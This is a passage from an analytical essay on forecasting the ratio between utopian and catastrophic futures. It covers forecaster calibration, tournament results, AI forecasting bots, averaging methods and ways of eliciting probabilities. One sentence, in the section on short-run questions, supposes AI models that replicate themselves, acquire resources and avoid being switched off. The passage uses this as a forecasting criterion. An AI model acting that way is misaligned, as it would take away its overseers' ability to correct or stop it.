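It is also unclear how much of the favorite-longshot bias comes from mistaken beliefs. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) describes economists' two competing explanations for high longshot prices, which are that people misjudge the probability or that they enjoy the gamble. Only misjudgment would distort a stated probability of catastrophe. Page and Clemen, in a 2013 study that Bürgi and colleagues discuss, found the bias on the InTrade market only for contracts that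 were far from closing. They attributed it to traders discounting money they would not receive for a long time. This problem would be extreme in a market on the year 2100.

### The Space Shuttle

In an appendix to the 1986 report on the Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. Over 135 flights, NASA lost two Shuttles and their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. That rate, about 1 in 68, is much closer to the engineers' estimate.

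Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2% to 5%. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the engineers' figure was right, and about one in a million if the managers' figure was right. The observed rate is about 1,500 times the managers' estimate, and even the bottom of the interval is nearly 200 times that estimate.

Before Challenger, the Shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, which suggests only that the risk was below about 12% per flight. Both estimates fitted that record, so it could not have settled the argument in advance. NASA also kept improving the Shuttle, so the 1.5% is an average over a changing risk. A later NASA analysis put the risk at roughly one in ten for the first flights and one in 90 for the last.

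The managers' estimate was too low, which is the opposite of the longshot bias, and they had reasons to want a low number. The case is famous because it ended badly, so it can't show how often experts make this mistake. But it does show that a skilled organisation with test data and a strong interest in the answer can be wrong by three orders of magnitude. People who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe also have a strong interest in the answer, but they don't have test data.

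### Does short-run skill carry over?

If the best short-run forecasters agreed about extinction, their opinion might deserve extra weight. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether they do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) analyses the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first, all of which are about the short run.

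Both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to the outcomes that occurred. The first three rows are tests of language models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
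| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four events were independent, the combined result would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all four, so they are better treated as one large surprise than as four. A 2.3% forecast for something that happened also doesn't prove bad calibration, because about one in 43 events given that probability should happen even when the forecaster is well calibrated.

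The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Neither group's individual forecasters did better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that did not occur. A rule that always predicts no change scores very well on such questions until one of the events occurs. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

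The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So short-run accuracy doesn't lend credibility to either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones. But the analysis could easily have missed a weak relationship, because it used only 38 questions and the groups differed little in accuracy.

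The short-run questions may also have been the wrong ones for testing long-run forecasts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) reported that experts and superforecasters agreed on many of these questions but disagreed strongly about the risks the questions were meant to help predict. If two people expect the same thing in 2030, we can't use the result to tell which of them is right about 2100.

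A later project looked for better questions and mostly failed to find them. It brought together 22 people, about 11 on each side of the argument. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that learning the answer to the best short-run question would, in expectation, close that gap by only about one percentage point. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if independent evaluators found that AI models could replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off, but the sceptics gave this only about a 1% chance of happening by 2030.

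The same two groups disagreed much less about the long run. When asked about a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including the loss of half of humanity together with a large drop in wellbeing, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 on the first question and 1.3 on the second. The second question is more relevant to an outcome ratio about humanity's whole future, but forecasts that far ahead are also the hardest to connect to any track record.

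More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, or about 1.09 to 1. Because a low forecast gains so little support each time the event doesn't happen, it takes a great many questions to show that a forecaster is right about small risks.

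### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the platform Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

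A second comparison gives a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) finds that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Because the human forecasts date from 2024, the institute has to adjust for differences between old and new questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term and rich in data. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its point about short horizons is hard to dispute. The questions in Metaculus's spring round were also short-term, with all 297 resolving between January and May 2026.

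If an AI system matches superforecasters on questions about this year's events, that is little evidence that its ratios between catastrophic and utopian outcomes are reliable. Two forecasters can have nearly the same average score even if one gives rare events 1% and the other 0.01%. Superforecasters' own accuracy about extinction is also unknown. If the system also gave extinction a 0.4% chance, that would hardly count as independent confirmation, since their published estimates were probably in its training data.

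AI could help with the problem of sample size. ForecastBench generates many of its questions automatically from economic, financial and other data, and a model can answer thousands of them. That would be enough to test whether events it gives a 0.1% chance happen about once in a thousand times. A good result would be the best evidence so far that any forecaster is calibrated at that level, but only for events like sudden jumps in a stock price.

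### Why neither end can be scored

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts of it, so the surviving records will make low estimates look good even if they are wrong. Suppose 100 civilisations each face a 10% risk of extinction, and each has one forecaster who says 10% and another who says 0.1%. About 90 civilisations survive, and in all of them the second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.000001 against 0.01. The first forecaster, who was right about the risk, scores better only in the roughly ten civilisations where nobody is left to calculate the scores.

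Humanity's past has the same defect. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 3,000 centuries, so the 3/n rule would put the risk of extinction at no more than about 0.1% per century. But only a species that has survived can make this calculation, and technologies that could have killed everyone existed in hardly any of those centuries.

People might live through some catastrophes, such as permanent disempowerment or a future worse than an empty universe. They could confirm that things had gone badly, but not that the situation was permanent, because it might still change after their deaths.

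People would be around to judge a utopia, but they would have no agreed test for it. To apply MacAskill and Moorhouse's threshold, they would need to know how good the best feasible future was and which theory of value was correct. The tournament had to rely on one philosopher's verdict even for artificial general intelligence, which is far easier to recognise than a utopia. A civilisation that passed every test in the year 3000 could still collapse in 4000, so any verdict that utopia had been achieved would be provisional.

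## How do errors in two estimates combine in their ratio?

Someone who gives utopia a 10% chance and catastrophe a 5% chance has an outcome ratio of 2. If each probability could easily be wrong by a factor of three to five, the ratio could be wrong by a factor of ten. The ratio's error depends on the size of the two errors and on whether they tend to go in the same direction.

Logarithms make this easy to work out, because they turn division into subtraction. If R is the ratio, G the probability of utopia and B the probability of catastrophe, then

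log R = log G − log B

so the error in log R is the error in log G minus the error in log B. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard deviations of those two errors and r the correlation between them. The standard formula for the variance of a difference gives

Var(log R) = s₁² + s₂² − 2 r s₁ s₂

With natural logarithms, a standard deviation of 1 means a typical error of a factor of about 2.7. If the errors follow a normal curve on this scale, the 10% has a 90% range from about 2% to 52%, and the 5% has one from 1% to 26%. The ratio then has these ranges:

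| Correlation of the errors | Standard deviation of log R | 90% range of the ratio | Chance that catastrophe is really the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 to 10 | 24% |
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.2 to 20 | 31% |
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 0.1 to 35 | 34% |

The normal curve is only an approximation, since it leaves about a 1% chance that the probability of utopia is above 100%.

A log error of 1 is also small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle 90% of forecasts of AI extinction spanned a factor of nearly 400,000, which corresponds to a log standard deviation of about 3.9. If a person's estimate of catastrophe were that uncertain and her estimate of utopia had a log error of 1, the log error of the ratio would be 4.0. Errors combine through their squares, so the smaller one adds little here, and learning the exact probability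 of utopia would only reduce the ratio's log error to 3.9.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

An error that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor doesn't change their ratio. Someone whose estimates for rare events are all double the correct value would state 20% and 10% instead of 10% and 5%, and the ratio would still be 2. Compression only partly cancels, because it inflates the smaller probability by a greater factor than the larger one.

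Optimism raises the estimated chance of utopia and lowers the estimated chance of catastrophe, so the two errors multiply in the ratio. If the true chances are 10% and 5%, an optimist who is off by a factor of 1.5 on each states 15% and 3.3%, a ratio of 4.5. A pessimist with the opposite bias states 6.7% and 7.5%, a ratio of 0.9. The two ratios differ by a factor of about five, although each probability is off by a factor of only 1.5.

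Because probabilities must add up to 100%, errors in the two estimates are also negatively correlated, though only weakly when both outcomes are unlikely. If a person raises utopia from 10% to 20% and lowers everything else proportionally, catastrophe falls only from 5% to 4.4%, so the ratio becomes 4.5 instead of the 4 it would be if catastrophe stayed at 5%. The effect is much stronger if she thinks almost every future is either utopian or catastrophic. Moving from 60% utopia and 40% catastrophe to 70% and 30% raises the probability of utopia by a sixth, but the ratio by more than half.

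Measuring r would require many pairs of estimates for which the right answers are known, and there are none for long-run futures. The spread of answers in a survey is a poor substitute, because it shows how people's opinions vary together, and those opinions could all share the same error.

### Adding the value ratio

The future is worth having if the margin, which is the outcome ratio divided by the value ratio, is above 1. Errors in the value ratio therefore matter as much as errors in the outcome ratio. If the two errors are independent, the variance of the log margin is the sum of the variances of the two log ratios.

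Suppose a person's best guess for the value ratio is 1, with a 90% range from 1/100 to 100. Its log error is 2.8, compared with 1.41 for the outcome ratio when the errors in its two probabilities are independent. Her best guess for the margin is then 2, with a 90% range from about 0.01 to 350, and the value ratio accounts for 80% of the variance. If she learned the exact probabilities of utopia and catastrophe and they confirmed her estimates, the margin's 90% range would still be 0.02 to 200. The chance that the true margin is unfavourable would fall only from 41% to 40%.

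### Averaging a ratio

Averaging the possible values of an uncertain ratio can give the wrong answer. Suppose someone gives utopia a 10% chance, and her estimate of catastrophe depends on an argument she thinks is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the argument is right, catastrophe has a 50% chance, and if it is wrong, 0.5%. Her outcome ratio is therefore either 0.2 or 20, and the average is 10.1.

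But her overall probability of catastrophe is the average of 50% and 0.5%, which is about 25%. Dividing 10% by 25% gives a ratio of 0.4. With a value ratio of 1, survival has negative expected value, but the average of the ratios makes it look like an excellent bet. Expected value depends on average probabilities, so she should use the ratio of averages. If the amounts of good and bad are also uncertain, she should average the product of probability and amount for each side before dividing.

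Health economists face the same choice when they estimate a treatment's cost per unit of benefit. Stinnett and Paltiel (1997), in *Estimating CE ratios under second-order uncertainty*, showed that the ratio of means follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, while the mean of the ratios is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. *Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* gives an example about scientific research in which the two methods produce 19 and 12, and warns that they may differ by orders of magnitude when there is a very small chance of enormous value.

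### The two-envelopes problem

Averaging a ratio can support two opposite conclusions. Suppose the worst suffering is equally likely to be 100 times or 1/100 as intense as the greatest happiness. The average ratio of suffering to happiness is (100 + 0.01)/2, or about 50, which makes the suffering seem about 50 times as important. The average ratio of happiness to suffering is also about 50, which suggests the reverse.

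This is a version of the two-envelopes problem. One envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and a person picks one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold twice as much as hers or half as much, which averages 1.25 times her amount, so it seems she should switch. But by the same reasoning, she should then switch back. The mistake is treating "her amount" as the same in both cases. If the envelopes hold $10 and $20, she gains $10 by switching when she has the smaller amount and loses $10 when she has the larger, so switching makes no difference on average.

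In a 2017 LessWrong discussion of s-risks, a commenter argued that a future of vast suffering could be more than a million times worse than extinction without being a million times less likely, so everyone should focus on s-risks. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that a ratio of a million to one would make s-risks the main concern, even after allowing for how likely and how preventable they are. But he rejected that ratio, arguing that the relevant number is the expected badness of the s-risk divided by the expected badness of extinction, while the commenter seemed to be using the expected value of the quotient.

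How bad extinction is depends here on how good the lost future could have been. Christiano cited Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), which asks whether a given amount of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain in minds designed for the purpose. The commenter replied that great happiness seems harder to produce than great suffering, because suffering requires only pain. Christiano answered that future minds might be very different from ours, and gave a chance above 25% that good can be produced as efficiently as bad. He added that evolution explains both our dread of intense suffering and our wish to go on living, so neither tells us much about what really matters. Knutsson (2017) disputes Shulman's case for equal efficiency but accepts that future beings could feel more pleasure and pain than humans can.

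Christiano's 25% makes an enormous difference if the uncertainty is about happiness. Suppose a unit of energy always produces 1 unit of suffering, but has a 75% chance of producing at most a millionth of a unit of happiness and a 25% chance of producing up to 1 unit. The average ratio of bad to good is then about 750,000, but the ratio of the averages is about 4. If happiness is instead fixed at 1 unit, and suffering has a 75% chance of being a million units and a 25% chance of being 1, the ratio of the averages is about 750,000. Anyone dividing the averages therefore also has to establish which quantity is uncertain, and measure both in a unit that stays the same in every case.

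### When there is no common unit

In the Reducing Suffering essay *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, which Christiano also cited, Brian Tomasik argues that a common unit solves the problem for factual uncertainty but not for moral uncertainty. Suppose happiness is just the rate at which certain neurons fire, a human has 1 unit of it, and two elephants together have either half a unit or 2 units, with equal probability. The elephants then have 1.25 units on average. Starting the calculation from the elephants changes nothing, because the unit is still a rate of firing.

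Moral theories don't share a unit in this way. Tomasik imagines a man called Jim, who lives fairly happily until he develops cancer at 23 and dies after months of pain. A traditional utilitarian thinks Jim's happiness outweighed his suffering by 10 to 1, and a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering more weight, thinks the suffering outweighed the happiness by 10 to 1. Someone who gives each theory a 50% chance might try to average their valuations.

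Tomasik scores Jim's happiness as 10 and his suffering as −1 for the traditional utilitarian. For the negative utilitarian, he could use either 10 and −100 or 0.1 and −1, because the ratio is the same. Averaging the two theories' values for Jim's life gives about −40 with the first pair and about +4 with the second. The choice of scale is arbitrary and doesn't change either theory's verdict, but it determines the sign of the average.

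The same thing happens with a value ratio. Suppose the two theories disagree in this way about a utopia and a catastrophe.

| How the two theories are put on one scale | Average good | Average bad | Value ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffering counts as 1 in both | 5.05 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Happiness counts as 10 in both | 10 | 50.5 | 5.05 |
| Best minus worst is 1 in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

An outcome ratio of 2 makes the future worth having on the first and third scales, but not on the second.

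The third scale follows what Tomasik calls the zero-one rule, which sets the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 under every theory. He doesn't accept it as a general solution, although it looks fair. Under this rule, a person unsure whether only her own welfare matters or that of all animals does would probably have to act selfishly, because it is much easier to bring one individual close to the best possible life than to do so for all animals. The rule also fails for theories with no best or worst outcome, such as those that set no limit on how bad things can be. Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in which representatives of each theory control a share of a person's resources and bargain over how to use them.

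Others have tried to find a common unit. *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* expresses the uncertainty relative to what we experience directly. Its author had been very sceptical of comparing value across theories, partly because of Tomasik's argument. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* accepts that some ways of averaging are wrong, but argues that the Moral Weights Project, which estimates how much different animals' welfare matters, doesn't use them. A person's own pains and pleasures may be a reasonable unit for comparing herself with a chicken, but they are less helpful for a utopia or catastrophe far outside anything she has felt.

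Comparing a forecast with each moral theory's threshold separately is safer than averaging value ratios across theories. A traditional utilitarian needs an outcome ratio above 0.1, and a negative utilitarian needs one above 10.

### Combining several people's ratios

Combining ratios from several people raises similar problems. Consider an invented panel of five, three of whom think catastrophe is more likely than utopia.

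| Person | Utopia | Catastrophe | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |
| B | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| C | 4% | 5% | 0.8 |
| D | 20% | 60% | 0.33 |
| E | 2% | 4% | 0.5 |

The panel's ratio depends on the method of combining the answers:

| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Mean of the individual ratios | 62 |
| Geometric mean of the individual ratios | 3.3 |
| Ratio of the medians | 2.5 |
| Ratio of the means | 0.94 |
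| Median of the individual ratios | 0.8 |

The mean of the individual ratios is the least useful method because it suffers from the two-envelopes problem. The mean ratio of utopia to catastrophe is 62, mostly because of A, but the mean ratio of catastrophe to utopia is 1.3, so each outcome appears more likely than the other. The remaining methods give consistent answers in both directions.

The ratios of 2 to 10 from the surveys of AI researchers are ratios of medians. In this panel, the ratio of medians is above 1 although most members have ratios below 1, because the median for utopia comes from B and the median for catastrophe from E. The median of individual ratios, which the Forecasting Research Institute used for shares of risk in LEAP, represents the middle member's opinion more accurately. But it doesn't reflect how extreme the other members' ratios are, so A's ratio could be 3 instead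 of 300 without changing it.

The ratio of means is the most sensitive to people who give catastrophe a high probability. Without D, it rises from 0.94 to 4.6, while the geometric mean rises from 3.3 to 5.9.

### What to do with zeros

Suppose A gives catastrophe a probability of zero instead of 0.1%. The two methods that use medians give the same answers, and the ratio of means barely changes. The mean and geometric mean of individual ratios become infinite. If another member gave utopia a probability of zero, the geometric mean would be undefined. Someone who gives zero to both outcomes has no ratio at all, so even the median of individual ratios can't include that person.

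Replacing the zero with a small number keeps the geometric mean finite, but the choice of number then drives the result.

| Treatment of A's zero | Geometric mean of the ratios |
|---|---|
| Leave A out | 1.1 |
| Replace it with 1% | 2.1 |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 3.3 |
| Replace it with one in a million | 13 |

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a prize-winning essay by Alex Bates, used the 1% replacement in a survey of 42 people about the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe. Bates needed to avoid zeros to work with odds, and he argued that people who write 0% mean "almost certainly not". He acknowledged that, oddly, an answer of 100% became 99% and so counted as less certain than 99.9%. Likewise, a person who wrote 0% for catastrophe would count as more worried than one who wrote 0.1%.

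### Arithmetic or geometric averages?

Bates estimated the risk of catastrophe at 1.6%, although his respondents' direct estimates averaged 23.2% and the product of their average answers for each step was 18.7%. His figure is low partly because he treated the steps as independent and partly because he summarised the results with a geometric mean of odds. If the chance of utopia is 10%, the ratio of utopia to catastrophe is about 6 with a 1.6% risk of catastrophe and about 0.4 with a 23.2% risk.

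Readers argued about the method in the comments on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023). Ted Sanders objected that a single answer of 0% would have made the whole estimate zero if Bates had left it in. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the mean of the probabilities, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla replied that arithmetic means have the opposite weakness, because in a group of ten the average is always at least a tenth of the highest estimate, however low the others are. He would ignore anyone who answers zero, or replace the most extreme answers with less extreme ones from the same group. He considered the independence assumption a more serious fault than the choice of mean.

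The choice also matters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Excluding zeros, Grilo calculated a mean annual risk of AI extinction about 22 times the geometric mean. If the estimate of utopia stayed the same, switching between the two means would change the outcome ratio by about the same factor.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for arithmetic means, partly because geometric means of odds can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling brings the total to 100%, but then the probability of one event depends on whether anyone asked about the others. This objection matters less for an outcome ratio, since rescaling multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, leaving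 their ratio unchanged.

The post also points out that arithmetic averaging is exactly right if one expert has the correct model and nobody knows which expert it is. A commenter responded with a lottery example. If nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean of the odds is about one in 20 million. Someone replied that averaging is a bad idea when the true probability is fairly well known and a few people are badly wrong, and suggested a median that leaves out extreme answers.

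Geometric averaging has some theoretical support too. Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that under certain assumptions it gives the same result as updating rationally on other people's opinions. When everyone starts from the same prior beliefs, arithmetic averaging cannot do this except in trivial cases. But sometimes no average is right. If two experts start at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, combining their evidence gives 10%, which is lower than either estimate.

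Sevilla's main argument is that geometric means of odds have scored better on complex forecasting questions. That is good evidence about ordinary forecasts, but errors at small probabilities, which matter most for a ratio, barely affect scores. Scoring well is also a different goal from making good decisions. One commenter on the post suggested choosing the scale to suit the purpose, averaging probabilities for bets and log odds for forecasting accuracy. A decision based on expected value is like a bet, so the ratio of means is the better choice, provided each member of the panel has a serious chance of being right.

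An analyst can keep a panel's range of estimates instead of reducing it to one number. *Opinion pooling*, a survey of methods for combining beliefs, also covers imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion as a set of probabilities. For the invented panel, that could mean keeping every ratio from 0.33 to 300. All five members would agree that the future is worth having if the value ratio is below 0.33 and not worth having if it is above 300.

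## Do better elicitation methods give better ratios?

Averaging can't remove an error that every member of a panel shares, so researchers have looked for better ways to ask the questions. Some of their methods make people's probability estimates more consistent and accurate. But almost all the evidence comes from questions with known answers, and few of those concern very rare events, so the case for these methods is stronger for a ratio of 2 than for a ratio of 10,000.

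### Asking for the ratio itself

In a paired comparison, a person chooses the likelier of two outcomes and states how many times as likely it is. Thomas Saaty developed the best-known version in the 1970s for ranking options such as houses and cars. In *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty (1999) limits each comparison to a scale from 1 to 9, arguing that judgements are stable only when people compare a few similar things at a time.

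Two futures may differ in probability by far more than a factor of 9, but Saaty reaches larger ratios by chaining comparisons. In his example, a lime is about 9.3 times as big as an unripe cherry tomato, a honeydew melon is 8.75 times as big as the lime, and a large watermelon is 6 times as big as the melon. The watermelon is therefore about 488 times as big as the tomato. Errors also multiply along the chain, so if all three comparisons are too low by a factor of 1.5, the final ratio is too low by a factor of 3.4. To compare a utopia with a 10% chance to a catastrophe with a 0.01% chance, a person would also need intermediate events at about 1% and 0.1% whose chances she can judge.

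*Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons* (Por and Budescu, 2017) derives probabilities from paired comparisons. Judges compare every pair of outcomes, and the researchers put the answers in a grid. They then take the geometric mean of each row and scale these means to add up to 100%, which gives the probabilities.

Because the judges compare every pair, the grid also shows whether their ratios are consistent. If a judge thinks a middling future is 4 times as likely as a utopia, and a utopia 5 times as likely as a future worse than an empty universe, she should think the middling future is 20 times as likely as the one worse than an empty universe. If she says 10 instead, her three ratios are inconsistent.

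| | Compared with A | Compared with B | Compared with C | Geometric mean | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, middling | 1 | 4 | 10 | 3.42 | 71.7% |
| B, utopia | 1/4 | 1 | 5 | 1.08 | 22.6% |
| C, worse than nothing | 1/10 | 1/5 | 1 | 0.27 | 5.7% |

Her direct answer for the ratio of utopia to catastrophe is 5, but her other two answers imply 10/4, or 2.5. The grid gives a compromise of about 4. *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees* (2021) instead treats such conflicts as a sign that the person holds several valid perspectives at once, and turns them into a spread of results, which here would range from 2.5 to 5.

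The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of outcomes, so the seven-step scale of futures by Soares and Bensinger would need 21 comparisons. *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks* (2019) also considers a shorter procedure that compares every event with a single "cornerstone" event. That would reduce the 21 comparisons to six but leave no spare answers for checking consistency.

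Por and Budescu tested their method in two studies. In the first, people judged joint events, such as a sunny day combined with a rise in the stock market. In the second, they learned how often invented pairs of events occurred and then estimated the probabilities. In both studies, the estimates from ratios were significantly more accurate than direct estimates. *Improving the assessment of subjective probabilities of joint and conditional events* (Por, 2013) found that paired comparisons gave more accurate answers than direct questions among people less comfortable with numbers.

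Paired comparisons may also reduce partition dependence. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities of Bounded Continuous Distributions*, Fan (2019) divided the range of a quantity into intervals in different ways and found that probabilities derived from ratios depended less on the division than direct estimates did. This would be valuable for long-run futures, which have no standard list.

These results are encouraging, but they concern common events, such as sunny days and rising markets. In the causes-of-death experiment, which did include rare events, asking for the ratio directly helped only when the true ratio was large.

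### Consistent answers can be wrong

Suppose A is really 16 times as likely as B, and B is 25 times as likely as C, so A is 400 times as likely as C. A person who compresses every ratio to its square root will answer 4, 5 and 20. Her answers pass the consistency check because 4 × 5 = 20, but the last one is too low by a factor of 20. Chaining wouldn't help, because multiplying square roots gives the square root of the product.

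Consistency is still some evidence of skill. Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein (2025), in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters*, note that more consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* reports that giving more weight to more consistent forecasters improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

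*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* describes an experiment in which making people's probabilities consistent always improved accuracy. But weighting people by their consistency helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. People were about as overconfident when they gave ratios as when they gave probabilities directly. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can give consistent probabilities for utopia and catastrophe, so consistency is probably weaker evidence of accuracy there than for ordinary forecasts.

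### Aids for very small probabilities

People need an answer scale that lets them distinguish 0.1% from 0.001%. They can write "1 in N", use a logarithmic scale where each step divides the probability by ten, or place their answer on a ladder of familiar risks such as death by lightning.

There is some evidence that finer scales help. The psychologist Barbara Mellers, in an email quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, wrote that scales with too few categories make geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman noted that greater precision improved accuracy especially for very rare events, such as mass atrocities.

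However, people given a finer scale may still not know where on it their answer belongs. Participants in the causes-of-death experiment still compressed the ratios when using a logarithmic scale. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell enormously when the Forecasting Research Institute switched to a 1-in-N format with a ladder of tiny risks.

In 2023 the institute announced plans to study the problem. Morris said it wanted to test whether top forecasters could judge tiny probabilities consistently and, in simulated worlds, accurately. A simulation can run a million times, so an event with a 1-in-100,000 chance would happen about ten times, enough for a rough check. This would solve the sample-size problem, but skill in a simulated world might not carry over to the real one. The institute was also testing new question formats, and suggested asking whether a risk is higher or lower than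 a reference risk, such as being struck by lightning.

The Forecasting Research Institute has since published work on the tournament's short-run accuracy, on biological risks from language models and on forecasting by AI systems. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of question formats is closer to the plan. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and the last was 0.58 when they gave values for fixed probabilities and 0.26 when they gave probabilities for fixed ranges. But the questions were about quantities such as exchange rates, and the lowest fixed probability was 5%. None of these studies shows whether forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, the example Morris used.

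Readers of the plan proposed simpler aids. Stan Pinsent suggested that people first choose an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrow it down. He also expected people to err mostly upwards, writing 0.001% when they believe 0.000001% far more often than the reverse. If he is right, people who think catastrophe is extremely unlikely will report outcome ratios that are too low.

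Vasco Grilo suspected that many forecasters imagined a smaller disaster than the one in the question. The tournament's extinction questions required the world population to fall to 5,000, a loss of 99.99994%, whereas a 99% loss would leave about 80 million people alive. He proposed asking about several levels of loss between these two. The answers could show how much of a stated 1% chance of extinction is really the chance of disasters from which humanity might recover.

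A more unusual option is to avoid probabilities. In *What I Disbelieve*, Go and Anderson (2026) asked people to rank their disbelief in a statement, with 0 for no disbelief and higher whole numbers for stronger disbelief. In a learning task, these ranks matched the objective probabilities more closely than people's probability estimates did.

But participants misjudged "or" statements by averaging the ranks of the two parts. They should have used the lower rank, because an "or" statement is at least as believable as its more believable part. Suppose each rank stands for a factor of ten, which simplifies the underlying theory. Someone who ranks permanent disempowerment at 2 (1%) and extinction at 4 (0.01%) would then rank "disempowerment or extinction" at 3 (0.1%). Using that as the denominator would make her outcome ratio ten times too high. It is safer to ask about each kind of catastrophe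 separately and add up the probabilities.

### Testing and questioning experts

The risk analyst Roger Cooke weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field whose answers he knows and they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. About nine in ten true answers should therefore fall between the low and high values. If five in ten fall outside, the expert is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than 0.2% of the time. Cooke gives such experts little or no weight and gives the most to well-calibrated experts with narrow ranges.

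Abigail Colson and Cooke evaluated the method in 2017 using 33 studies. They calculated the weights from 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the other 20%, averaging the results over different splits. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this strong would be about 0.07%. On new questions, the weighted combination was somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted one, so its advantage came from narrower ranges.

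Suitable test questions are hard to find for an outcome ratio. With ten questions, organisers can detect that someone's 90% ranges are too narrow, but they can learn almost nothing about whether a probability she puts at 0.1% should be 0.01%. They would also have to use short-run questions, because no long-run outcome is known yet. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

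The weights could therefore change a panel's ratio substantially without making it more accurate. In the invented panel of five, the ratio of the average probabilities was 0.94. If B and C did best on the test questions and shared all the weight, the ratio would be 2.3. If C and D did best, it would be 0.37.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", relies more on discussion. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds. Each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest, highest and best estimate. A facilitator then shows everyone the anonymous answers and leads a discussion of the evidence and what the question means. The experts answer again in private, and the facilitator averages the new answers without asking the group to agree. Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018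 with 76 people, whose estimates about the Great Barrier Reef generally improved after discussion.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 published claims about the probability of existential hazards. They found no single best method but recommended more use of Delphi and other structured ways of consulting experts. They also found that researchers often cite poorly made estimates when sounder ones exist.

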